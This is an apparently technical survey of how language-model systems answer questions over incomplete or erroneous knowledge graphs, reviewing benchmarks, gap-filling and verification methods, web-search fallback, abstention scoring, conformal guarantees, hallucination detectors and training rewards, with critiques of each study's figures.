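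El Khatib and Difallah (2026) point out in *Explore-over-Graph* that real graphs cover some kinds of entity much better than others, and cover obscure ones especially poorly. Random deletion removes famous facts as readily as obscure ones. Because models often know the famous facts already, random deletion may make gaps look easier to fill than they are in practice.

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark called BRINK that deletes only facts the rest of the graph implies. They constructed it as follows:

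1. A program searches the graph for rules, such as "if X has parent Z, and Z has child Y, then X and Y are siblings".
2. It finds places where the rule holds and deletes the conclusion, but keeps the facts that lead to it.
3. GPT-4 writes a question whose answer is in the deleted triple.

The program keeps a rule if its confidence is at least 0.3, where

confidence = cases where the conditions and the conclusion are both in the graph / cases where the conditions are in the graph

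A rule could therefore pass even if the graph confirmed it in only three cases out of ten. The true rate may be higher, since some unconfirmed conclusions may be true but missing from the graph, but many of the inferences are still only plausible. In one example, person 139 is the father of person 14, and person 205 is an uncle of person 14. Under BRINK's rule, 139 and 205 are brothers, but 205 could be the mother's brother. A model might reasonably decline to answer, and BRINK would count that as a failure.

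To check that models could answer the questions, the researchers gave GPT-4o both the rule and the facts, and it got 90% to 94% right. This shows that GPT-4o can apply a rule, but not that the rule is sound.

### Models seldom infer the deleted fact

BRINK covers a synthetic graph of family relationships, a small part of Freebase and a large part of Wikidata. Zhou and colleagues tested six systems from 2023 and 2024, including Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph, RoG and GNN-RAG, with models of the time such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-7B. Many questions have several correct answers, only one of which had its triple removed, so the researchers measured how often correct responses included that answer. The share fell for every system on every graph.

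They tested Generate-on-Graph separately, and its results show why this measure matters. On the family graph, the share of questions with at least one right answer only fell from 60% to 58% after the deletions. But among the responses with at least one right answer, the share that included the deleted answer fell from 96% to 28%. The system was mostly naming the other brothers, whose triples were still in the graph.

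Training helped systems cope with missing facts. On the Wikidata questions, with entity names visible, the untrained StructGPT had the best F1 of the six systems on the complete graph, but it fell from 81% to 40% when facts were missing. RoG and GNN-RAG, which were trained, started just below 80% and fell only to between 62% and 68%. However, they had trained on other BRINK questions that came from the same rules, so they may have learned those rules more than a general ability to infer. RoG also did worse than the untrained Plan-on-Graph on the simplest rules, where the missing fact was an existing one in reverse.

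To separate inference from memory, Zhou and colleagues replaced entity names with random numbers in their main tests, much as GraphWalk used meaningless labels. Models consistently scored higher with real names, which the team takes as a sign that they rely heavily on memory. But names also provide other clues. "New York" is recognisably a place, which helps a model choose between links even if it recalls nothing else about the city. The difference in scores therefore probably overstates the role of memory.

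About 70% of the failures happened because the system never retrieved a path that supported the answer. In the others, it had such a path but still answered wrongly. One question asked for the source of mortgage figures for New York City. The graph listed the US housing department as the source for Manhattan, but the system didn't find it and answered "Pace University". The test results don't show how often models invented an answer like this and how often they admitted they had none.

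### Which missing links do the most harm

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, asked a different question in August 2026: does it matter which links are missing? They took 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of evidence, and removed about 30% of the links in one of four ways:

- at random
- around the topic entities, but not touching an answer
- by type of relation, starting with the most common
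- near an answer, meaning links that touch it or are one hop away

The researchers ran 13 systems on the same questions before and after each deletion. For five of them, the table shows F1 with the full graph and the change in points after deletion. Generate-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph used Qwen2.5-7B. NSM is an older neural network that they trained for the task. The last two rows show models that had the graph in their prompt.

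| System | Full graph | Random | Around topic | By relation | Near answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSM | 46.7% | −3.0 | +24.1 | +5.2 | −12.1 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5% | −7.0 | −3.9 | −6.0 | −11.4 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7% | −12.1 | −2.3 | −8.9 | −19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.3% | −11.1 | −3.0 | −7.4 | −21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.0% | −6.7 | −1.2 | −5.5 | −17.0 |

Deleting links near the answer hurt every system most, by 10.3 to 21.3 points, partly because it can remove the answer's name from the model's input, so the model has nothing to copy. Deleting links around the topic entity did little harm to most systems and made NSM far more accurate, probably by removing distractions.

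The damage also depended on the graph's size. For the four models that had the graph in their prompt, deletions near the answer lowered scores by an average of 26.7 points with small graphs and 7.4 with large ones, which are more likely to contain another route to the answer.

An accuracy figure for a graph with 30% of its links missing is therefore hard to interpret without a description of which links are missing. Qwen2.5-7B still scored 64% after losing links near the answer, but MissDiag doesn't show whether models got such questions right by using other links or their memory.

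### Inferring the missing link

Explore-over-Graph, from September 2026, tries to fill gaps using patterns in the rest of the graph. Suppose it has reached Washington and finds no capital:

1. It lists the relations attached to Washington and adds others that are common for entities of the same type. Most states have a capital, so "capital" joins the list even though Washington lacks one.
2. A language model picks the relations that suit the question.
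3. A separate program scores the entities in the graph as possible capitals of Washington and keeps the best.
4. The language model chooses among these and decides whether it can answer.

The scoring program, ComplEx, represents each entity and relation as a list of complex numbers. It learns these lists from the triples still in the graph, so that true triples get high scores. The score for a triple (*h*, *r*, *t*) is

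φ(*h*, *r*, *t*) = Re(Σ *hₖ* · *rₖ* · *t̄ₖ*)

where the sum runs over positions *k* in the lists, *t̄ₖ* is the complex conjugate of *tₖ*, and Re takes the real part. Because only the last entity is conjugated, swapping Olympia and Washington can change the score.

El Khatib and Difallah tested the system with six language models, after deleting 40% of the needed triples at random. Their results on CWQ include a version with no graph at all:

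| Model | No graph | Incomplete graph | Complete graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54.1% | 55.7% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.0% | 53.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.5% | 61.3% | 66.1% |
| GPT-4 | 55.5% | 64.7% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 68.8% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% | 75.9% | 80.5% |

Using an incomplete graph instead of none raised GPT-4's score by 9 points, but raised the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-3.5-Turbo by less than 2. The paper describes scores with the incomplete graph as well above those without one, which is true only of GPT-4 among these three models. With Think-on-Graph, GPT-5.5 scored 74.1% on the incomplete graph, almost the same as it scored from memory. A strong model that already knows most of the answers may gain little from a damaged graph on this benchmark, although the graph might still give users something to check.

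Some of the system's apparent lead over older methods is also doubtful, because El Khatib and Difallah copied several of the older methods' scores from earlier papers. They list Generate-on-Graph with GPT-3.5-Turbo at 44.3% on the incomplete CWQ graph, about 10 points below what GPT-3.5-Turbo scored without a graph in their own tests. Other researchers reported only 38.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo without a graph, so the prompts, model versions or scoring probably differed.

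The ranking program is the main bottleneck. On WebQSP, the correct entity for the first hop ranked 2nd on average with a complete graph, 15th with 40% of the needed triples missing, and 51st with 80% missing. With 40% missing, nine in ten of the system's wrong answers came from searches that never found the right entity.

An inferred link is only a prediction. El Khatib and Difallah count an answer as "graph-grounded" if a retrieved chain supports it, but such a chain can include links that the program predicted, which a user couldn't look up because the graph doesn't contain them.

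Other systems use the surrounding structure without adding links. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (Wang, Wang and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a graph that has no link from Alan Turing to Bletchley Park but contains the facts that he belonged to Hut 8 and that Hut 8 was at Bletchley Park. The paper's system, GraSP, uses a graph neural network to turn the whole neighbourhood into numbers that a small language model can process alongside the question. The small model picks out relevant entities, and GPT-5.2 writes the answer. With 40% of the needed triples missing, GraSP scored 68.6% on CWQ, against 61.4% for Generate-on-Graph, also using GPT-5.2. *GR-Agent* (2025) instead has the model search for alternative paths, like the one through Hut 8, using graph tools and a record of the evidence it has found.

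### Correct links that no passage supports

Generate-on-Graph fills gaps in the graph from the language model's memory. One safeguard is to accept a new link only if a written source supports it. Kang, Fu and Zhao's *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (June 2026) tested whether such support reliably indicates that a link is correct. The researchers knew which links were missing, so they could check each new link against the graph and, separately, against text.

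They compared Generate-on-Graph with their own system, TGComplete, using Qwen2.5-7B for both. At a gap, TGComplete searches Wikipedia, extracts a possible answer and gives it this score:

score = 0.35 × agreement + 0.65 × support

Agreement rises from 0 to 1 with the number of articles that mention both entities. Support depends on whether the language model judges that the passages state the fact, with 1 for yes, 0.6 for unsure and 0 for no. TGComplete accepts the link if the score is at least 0.5 and the link doesn't contradict the graph, for example by giving a state a second capital. An unsure verdict adds 0.39 to the score, so a link can still pass if enough articles mention both entities. If no link passes after further searches, the system leaves the gap open.

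The table shows the results for 300 questions from each benchmark, with 40% deletion. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether a passage supported each link.

| | CWQ: from memory | CWQ: from text | WebQSP: from memory | WebQSP: from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links added | 507 | 158 | 370 | 257 |
| Links that exactly match a deleted triple | 2.6% | 15.2% | 13.5% | 21.4% |
| Links that a passage supports | 2.3% | 16.8% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
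| Questions answered correctly | 39.3% | 38.3% | 64.0% | 68.3% |

At least 78% of the links that either system added were wrong by the strict measure, which required a match to have the same two entities and the same relation. Some of these links may have been true but worded differently.

TGComplete's verification was also weak. It accepted only links that it rated as well supported, but DeepSeek-V3 found support for only about one in six of these on CWQ and one in eight on WebQSP. Qwen2.5-7B both proposed and judged the links, and the researchers found that it judged its own proposals leniently.

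Kang and colleagues then looked only at correct links, this time including those that repeat a triple still in the graph. They searched all 6,040 articles in their collection for statements of each fact. Between 76% and 96% of the correct links had no supporting article, depending on the benchmark, system and deletion rate. With Generate-on-Graph on CWQ, an initial search found no support for 96% of the correct links and 96% of the incorrect ones, so finding a supporting passage did not help distinguish between them.

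Much of this comes from the way graphs store facts. For example, no article will contain the fact that an unnamed Freebase record has Washington as its exporting place. Other facts are spread over several sentences or documents, and obscure entities may not have an article at all. An article can also mention both entities without supporting the fact that links them. The search for evidence that English is spoken in Cyprus found an article that contained both words only because it mentioned James II of Cyprus.

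The figure of 76% to 96% applies to a search that required one article to support the whole fact. Combining passages, reading tables or searching the wider web could find support for more links. The study also gives good reason not to treat a missing passage as proof that a link is false, since by the broader definition, 24% of the links that TGComplete rejected on CWQ and 50% of those it rejected on WebQSP were correct.

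A passage still has some value as evidence. The links that TGComplete took from text were correct more often than those Generate-on-Graph took from memory. Kang and colleagues credit the verification step, but the improvement could also come from searching for candidates in text. The same verification rejected 77% to 89% of links from memory, though the researchers don't report how many of the remaining links were correct.

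Surprisingly, these wrong links hardly affected the answers. The two systems' accuracy did not differ statistically significantly on either benchmark. Kang and colleagues traced the correct answers and found that 91% to 97% did not depend on any unsupported link. On CWQ, about two thirds of them were reachable through true links alone, and about 30% came straight from the model. The false links are still hallucinations in the trajectory, and someone reading it to check the answer could not easily spot them.

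The model's memory probably matters even more when the missing facts are recent. On IKGWQ, a set of questions about facts too new for the graph, Generate-on-Graph scored 13.5% with Qwen2.5-7B in this study and 60.3% with GPT-5.2 in the GraSP tests. The samples and scoring may have differed, but a gap this large suggests the newer model already knew many of the answers.

### Searching the web when the graph runs out

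A model that can also search text doesn't have to guess when the graph lacks the answer. Song, Liu and colleagues (*Plan Then Retrieve*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search a graph first and turn to the web if necessary. Their system, Graph-RFT, starts by writing a plan that divides the question into steps and shows which depend on others.

One example asks which team the basketball player Nate Robinson plays for, given that its mascot is called Rocky. The model plans to find the teams with that mascot, find Robinson's teams, and take whatever appears in both lists. The graph links Rocky to the Denver Nuggets but returns no team for Robinson. The model therefore searches the web, finds a list of his teams and correctly picks the Nuggets. (The same web page says he was by then playing in Lebanon, so the answer is correct only if "plays for" includes former teams.)

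In the first of two training stages, the model imitates 4,862 trajectories from a larger model, QwQ-32B. Song and colleagues kept only trajectories with a correct answer and a sensible plan. The answer also had to come from the graph, without a web search, if the graph was complete, and from the web if it was incomplete.

The second stage uses GRPO. A well-formed attempt earns the F1 score of its answer, with a minimum of 0.1. An attempt that earns nothing this way can still get 0.1 for retrieving the right answer, or lose 0.1 for using the web when the graph is complete or failing to use it when the graph is incomplete. The penalty is meant to teach the model when to use each tool, but under the published formula it can only apply to badly formatted attempts, unless the code works differently.

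The next table shows accuracy with 40% of the needed triples missing:

| Version | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | SimpleQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 49.4% | 69.7% | 58.9% | 53.8% |
| Graph and web | 55.3% | 74.2% | 63.5% | 61.7% |
| Graph and planning | 62.6% | 83.4% | 69.1% | 57.3% |
| Graph, web and planning | 67.2% | 86.3% | 73.3% | 62.4% |

Web search added 3 to 5 points to the version that could already plan. Planning added 10 to 12 points to the version with web search on the three multi-hop benchmarks, but less than a point on SimpleQuestions, where each question needs a single fact. With a complete graph, the full system scored 80.7% on CWQ, so web search made up for only part of the missing information.

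These tests also favour web search because the deleted facts were public and mostly well known. A company searching a graph of its own suppliers can't expect to find missing facts on the web.

### Knowing when to decline

Graph-RFT's reward gives the model little reason to abstain when no source has the answer. A well-formed guess earns 1 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong, while a well-formed admission that the evidence is missing earns 0.1. If the system reaches its search limit, it answers from memory.

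Training a model to reason may make this problem worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises and missing details. It compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with versions that lacked the additional training. The reasoning models were 24% worse on average at recognising when to abstain. They often invented the missing details, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. Letting them reason longer made them more accurate on answerable questions but usually worse at abstaining.

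None of these questions required a graph search, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figure may not hold for newer ones. But the result is what we would expect from training that rewards correct answers. Kirichenko and colleagues separately tested a model at successive stages of training and found that the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. A carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, though the researchers doubt that it improves the models' underlying judgement.

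Abstaining more often has a cost too, because a cautious model also refuses questions it would have got right. Suppose that a model would answer 65 of 100 questions correctly if it had to answer them all, and that it can be set to decline when its confidence is low:

| Setting | Right | Wrong | Declined | Needless refusals | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 65 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 65% |
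| Cautious | 60 | 10 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| Very cautious | 43 | 2 | 55 | 22 | 96% |

The best setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A scoring rule can reflect this by giving one point for a right answer, none for declining, and subtracting *c* points for a wrong one. With *c* = 0, as on most benchmarks, always answering scores highest, with 65 points. With *c* = 1, the cautious setting scores highest, with 50. With *c* = 10, which might suit a question about drug doses, only the very cautious setting scores above zero, with 23.

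If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering is worthwhile when *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

For *c* = 1 the threshold is 50%, and for *c* = 10 it is about 91%. The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If half of a model's answers at 91% confidence are wrong, it will answer far too often.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

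Conformal prediction avoids relying on the model's own estimate of its confidence. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will include the right one. To get sets that include it at least 90% of the time:

1. Collect questions with known answers that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them.
2. For each one, measure how badly the correct answer fits according to the model, for example as 1 minus the model's confidence in it.
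3. Sort these 99 misfit scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate whose misfit is no higher than the threshold.

This works because the misfit score of the new question's correct answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order among the other 99, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but the sets will be larger and less useful. *Conformalized Answer Set Prediction for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to programs that predict missing links, like the one in Explore-over-Graph.

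The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the 99 questions and the new one were equally likely to appear in any order. If the 99 came from a graph with random deletions and the new question concerns an obscure entity that the graph barely covers, the assumption fails and the true rate could be much lower than 90%. The same can happen if the graph goes out of date after the researchers set the threshold.

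If the search doesn't find the correct answer, the set can't include it, however the candidates are scored. In this example, if that happened for 10 or more of the 99 questions, no finite threshold would provide the promised guarantee. The set would have to include every entity in the graph.

The 90% also applies to all questions together, not separately to those the model answers. Suppose a system answers only when its set contains a single candidate. Over 1,000 questions, about 100 sets may miss the correct answer. If 500 sets contain one candidate and all 100 misses are among them, the system will be right on only 400 of the 500 questions it answers, or 80%.

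### When the graph is wrong

A model may notice when a fact is missing from the graph, but a search that returns a false fact still appears to succeed. If the graph lists Seattle as the capital of Washington, the model has to choose between that triple and its memory. Trusting the graph lets the model correct outdated memories but also makes it repeat the graph's errors. *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Dell'Oro, 2026) studies this conflict by pairing questions with versions of a graph whose alterations range from slight to comical.

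*Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?* (Sui, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced OKGQA, a benchmark that tests how such errors affect longer answers. Its questions are open-ended, so the researchers score both the overall quality of a response and the factual accuracy of its individual statements. A second version, OKGQA-P, damages the graph by swapping relations between triples, replacing a relation with a different one, redirecting links to the wrong entities and deleting links. The first three changes can turn (Olympia, capital of, Washington) into a false statement, while deletion only creates a gap.

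Sui and colleagues found that graphs could still reduce hallucination when a moderate share of their links was wrong, but the benefit shrank as that share grew. One likely reason is that a response to an open-ended question draws on many triples, so a single false one affects only part of it. On the apple-tree question, one false triple would make the whole answer wrong.

Random damage is also easier to notice than many real errors. Redirecting a link at random might make a fruit the capital of Washington State, which a model can reject as absurd, whereas Seattle is a believable mistake. A rule that each state has one capital would expose a conflict if the graph listed both Seattle and Olympia, but it wouldn't show which was correct. Someone who can edit the graph could also plant believable false triples that affect the questions where errors would do the most harm.

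## From retrieved facts to the written answer

A model can retrieve every fact it needs and still give a false answer. Suppose that a search for the apple-tree question has put these lines in the prompt:

- Apple Tree, exported in, record 1
- record 1, exporting place, Washington
- Washington, capital, Olympia
- Washington, largest city, Seattle

The model might still write "Seattle", the city most people associate with Washington. It might reverse the direction of a link, or repeat an error learned in training instead of using the triple. If the prompt contained several hundred other lines, it might miss the one about Olympia.

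### How a graph looks as text

Language models read text in sequence, so software has to write the triples out one after another, a step called linearisation. Washington is a single node in the graph, with links leading out of it, but in the prompt the triples about Washington are linked only by the repeated name and could be hundreds of lines apart. If the software leaves out the identifiers, the state and the president may both appear as "Washington".

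The direction of a link is also easy to lose. In Wikidata, the relation "child" points from parent to child, so (Anna, child, Ben) means that Ben is Anna's child. Written as "Anna child Ben", it could easily be misread to mean that Anna is Ben's child.

*KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) describes five common ways of writing a graph as text, from a plain list of triples to formats that group all the facts about an entity. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested seven formats with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 125 questions about Wikidata, the prompt contained 50 triples built around the path in the question's formal query. This removed most retrieval errors, but about a quarter of the prompts still lacked some of the answers.

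On one-hop questions, F1 differed by 23 points between the best and worst formats. Relation names probably explain much of this gap, since two formats replaced them with codes, such as P17 for "country". On three-hop questions the gap was less than 4 points, but those questions came from a harder benchmark on which every format scored low. The order of the triples made no measurable difference.

### One fact among many

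Canedo also tested whether irrelevant triples distract a model. Four of the models always received 50 triples, including the path to the answer. Replacing all the triples outside that path, about half the prompt, with triples from an unrelated question hardly changed F1 (57.9% before and 58.3% after). In a separate test, F1 stayed between 73% and 75% whether the prompt contained only the path or as many as 200 triples.

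Older and smaller models were more easily distracted, as Llama-3.1-8B was in the SubgraphRAG tests. Even o4-mini could not handle GraphWalk's largest graphs. A few hundred triples are probably safe with a strong model, but thousands probably are not.

The irrelevant triples had one small effect. The models had to quote the triples they used, and the share of quoted triples that matched the prompt fell from 91.4% to 88.8%. Canedo concludes that the models cited irrelevant triples more often. But an irrelevant triple in the prompt would still count as a match under the stated definition, so the drop may instead reflect misquoted or invented triples.

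### Memory against evidence

Canedo cites two studies of what models do when retrieved text contradicts their memory. In one, models replaced their own answer with the retrieved one about 60% of the time. In the other, they kept their own answer more than 80% of the time when the question was about a popular entity.

Even irrelevant facts can keep a model from correctly answering from memory. Canedo gave models the triples for a different question and told them to use their own knowledge as well. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost all of their ability to answer from memory. GPT-5 did slightly better with the unrelated triples than with none (38.7% against 33.4%), though a difference in the instructions could explain this. The unrelated triples did not contradict the right answer, so the test did not create a true conflict.

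Developers often tell models to use only the facts provided, and models follow this instruction closely. When the prompt contained no facts, adding the instruction lowered F1 from 29.9% to 3.5%. Canedo could not measure how much the instruction reduces accuracy when the facts are correct, because the instruction also changed the format of the answers, which affected the scoring.

The same instruction to use only the provided facts had produced a false result in an earlier version of the work, where it applied only to models with a graph. Models without one could answer freely, so the graph appeared to lower F1 by 34 points on four-hop questions. When both received identical instructions, the graph clearly helped on questions of one to three hops. It also seemed to help on four-hop questions, but there were only 12 of them.

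Relying on the graph can also produce a false answer. Alansari and Luqman distinguish faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the input or the user's instructions, from factuality hallucinations, which conflict with real-world facts. If the graph names a mayor who has left office and the model correctly names the new one, its answer is true but unfaithful to the graph.

### A detector that looks inside the model

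*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, December 2025) presents a detector that combines two measures, using a model's internal calculations to estimate whether an answer is false.

The first uses attention weights, which show how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes a new one. A model calculates these weights separately in many units, called heads, in each of its layers. Path reliance degree, or PRD, compares attention to the triples on the shortest path between the question's entities and the correct answer with attention to everything else:

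PRD = (1 / *LH*|*A*|) · Σ (α_path − α_other)

The sum runs over *L* layers, *H* heads and |*A*| tokens in the answer. For one answer token in one head, α_path is the total weight on the path triples and α_other is the total weight on all other tokens. The weight on a token *j* is

αⱼ = exp(*aⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*aₖ*)

where *aⱼ* is the model's raw attention score for that token, and the sum covers all the tokens it can attend to. The weights therefore add up to 1. If the path triples get 80% of the attention and everything else gets 20%, PRD is 0.6.

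The second measure, the semantic alignment score or SAS, tests whether the answer resembles the retrieved facts inside the model. The software takes the list of numbers **h** that represents an answer token near the model's last layer. It then runs each triple on the path, and selected neighbouring triples, through the same model to get a list **g** for each one. The score for a token is its similarity to the closest triple:

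SAS(token) = max over triples of (**h** · **g**) / (|**h**| |**g**|)

An answer's SAS is the average of its tokens' best-match scores. If the best matches for a two-token answer score 0.5 and 0.4, its SAS is 0.45.

Li and colleagues expected false answers to have a high PRD and a low SAS. They interpret a high PRD as a sign that the model took a shortcut without using the surrounding facts, and a low SAS as a sign that it relied less on the triples and more on its memory.

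Both interpretations have problems. On a one-hop question, the shortest path is the fact that answers it, so a good model should attend to that path. SAS accepts a match with any triple in the set, so it could give "Seattle" a high score for matching the triple about Washington's largest city. SAS might therefore detect an answer that comes from the model's memory but miss one that comes from the wrong triple.

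### How well the detector works

The test used only the one-hop questions from MetaQA, a set of questions about films. Each prompt contained 20 triples, including the ones that answer the question. An answer counted as a hallucination if it did not match the reference exactly and its F1 was below 0.3.

In 5,000 answers from Llama-2-7B, false ones had a clearly lower SAS on average but only a slightly higher PRD. For the full detector, the researchers added simple text features such as length, repeated words and the number of commas. They then trained a standard classifier on 37,500 questions, setting aside a fifth of them for validation.

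The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model considers its answer) | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Average confidence per token | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Highest confidence in any token | 0.50 | 0.44 |
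| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Embedding divergence (difference in meaning) | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Contradiction, as judged by a language model | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| PRD alone | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SAS alone | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| PRD, SAS and text features | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The full detector did much better than the alternatives, but most of its advantage came from the text features. With Llama, the two internal measures together did slightly worse than embedding divergence. The features may also be specific to this test. For example, the number of commas might matter mainly because the model had to answer with a list.

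Li and colleagues also describe the rival methods BERTScore and embedding divergence inconsistently. They say in one place that these methods compare the model's answer with the reference answer, and in another that they compare it with the question. Comparing an answer with the question would be a weak test of whether the answer is true.

With Llama, the full detector caught 52% of the false answers, and 56% of the answers it flagged were false. If 130 out of 1,000 answers were false, it would catch about 67 of them, miss 63 and also flag 52 true answers.

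A bigger obstacle is that PRD and SAS both depend on the shortest path to the correct answer, which is unknown in real use. The researchers say the detector needs no labelled answers, but their procedure uses them to find the path. Using the path to the model's proposed answer instead would create a different detector, which would need its own test.

The detector also needs the model's attention weights and internal representations, so, like GCR's constraint, it generally works only with models that researchers run themselves.

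### Two hops change the pattern

The same team extended the work to harder questions and to tables in May 2026. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, renamed PRD "structural shortcut reliance" but kept the formula. They divided the answers into four groups by whether each measure was high or low, and calculated the share of false answers in each:

| Attention to the path | Alignment with the triples | False answers, one hop | False answers, two hops |
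|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that alignment is the more stable signal, and the group with low attention and high alignment did have the fewest false answers each time. But on two-hop questions, attention separated the groups much better than alignment did. This may be because questions with many correct answers have more triples on their paths, which would raise the attention measure and might also make the questions harder.

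The follow-up also reports AUCs of 0.83 and 0.85 for a detector described as using only the two internal measures. The earlier detector had the same scores with text features included, but in the earlier tests the two measures alone scored only 0.66 and 0.67.

The team acknowledges that its evidence is correlational and covers models of up to 7 billion parameters. To show that weak alignment causes false answers, researchers would need to change the alignment and see whether the answers changed too.

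### Teaching models to reason along graph paths

Reasoning at length might prevent some of these errors by giving a model the chance to check each link before it answers. Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Follow the Path*, tried to teach models to reason more accurately using paths from Wikidata. Their method, fs1, has three steps:

1. For each of about 3,500 questions from CWQ, software finds the shortest paths in Wikidata between the question's entities and the correct answer.
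2. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, answer the questions with these paths in the prompt.
3. Smaller models learn to imitate the reasoning that led to correct answers, which came to about 3,900 examples.

The graph is used only to prepare the training examples. In the tests, the smaller models received just the question and had to answer from memory.

The second step shows that retrieved facts can be hard to use. The two large models answered 65% of the questions correctly with the paths in the prompt, up from 49% without them. They still got about a third wrong, even though the paths were supposed to lead to the correct answer. Wikidata may not have had a useful path for some questions.

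For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained models on reasoning that the large models wrote without the paths. The table gives the average accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models over six benchmarks, with one attempt per question.

| Model size | No extra training | Prompted to think step by step | Trained on ordinary reasoning | Trained on reasoning with graph paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 10.8% | 14.8% | 15.3% | 16.9% |
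| 1.5B | 22.0% | 23.3% | 22.2% | 22.0% |
| 3B | 28.2% | 28.8% | 31.8% | 28.1% |
| 7B | 35.9% | 36.3% | 36.0% | 34.7% |
| 14B | 39.0% | 40.6% | 40.9% | 40.2% |
| 32B | 41.8% | 42.4% | 41.9% | 42.0% |

The graph paths clearly helped only the smallest model. At every other size, training with them did no better on average than asking the model to think step by step. The results also varied by benchmark. With graph paths, the 7B model improved from 37.6% to 40.8% on CWQ, the source of the training questions, but fell from 58.0% to 49.2% on WebQSP.

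Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise that when the 32B model made 16 attempts at each question, training with graph paths raised the share of questions with at least one correct attempt by 6 to 14 points over the original model. This gain is useful if something can pick out the correct answer. It does not show that a user who sees only one answer would get false answers less often, because a question with 15 false answers and one correct one counts as a success.

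They also report that the method helped most on questions of three or more hops. That group is not very reliable, because it includes questions for which they had no Wikidata relations and assumed more than three hops were needed.

### How training can reward invented reasoning

In *KnowRL*, Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training for correct answers can make hallucination worse. If a model invents a fact in its reasoning but still reaches the right answer, the reward reinforces both the invention and the answer. The reward also encourages guessing.

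Their method, KnowRL, trains models with GRPO and a reward that has three parts:

- 1 point for following the required format, or −1 for not following it
- 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer
- up to 1 point for the share of statements in the reasoning that a knowledge source supports

GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into separate statements and checks each one. If we leave aside the other parts of the reward, answering earns a model more on average than declining only if its chance of being right is above two thirds.

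KnowRL reduced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and the model answered about five questions correctly both before and after. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from declining to answer rather than from learning more facts. This is still useful, since a refusal is better than a false statement.

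The tests also suggest that the reward for supported statements mattered less than the reward for refusing:

| Reward | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and supported statements | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and correctness, with credit for refusing | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three parts | 57.7% | 40.7% |
| All three parts, but with a penalty for refusing | 78.7% | 20.3% |

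Adding the check on statements to the correctness reward reduced wrong answers by 3 percentage points, or nine questions. On a similar Chinese benchmark, the same addition increased wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. Ren and colleagues offer a plausible explanation of how rewards can reinforce invented reasoning, but these results are better evidence for giving credit for refusals.

Researchers disagree about how widespread the problem is. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes one study in which models hallucinated less when trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but more when trained with only one of them. In another study, reinforcement learning often increased hallucination even after fine-tuning.

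### When longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning is more likely to help when the evidence is already in the prompt. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested two Claude models with and without extended thinking. Thinking reduced errors in reading the supplied information from 2.8% to 1.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.7% to 1.7% for Opus 4.6. But when the models had to predict what would happen next, thinking raised errors from 19.7% to 24.0% for Sonnet and from 20.1% to 25.2% for Opus. Predicting an outcome gives a model more chances to invent intermediate steps.

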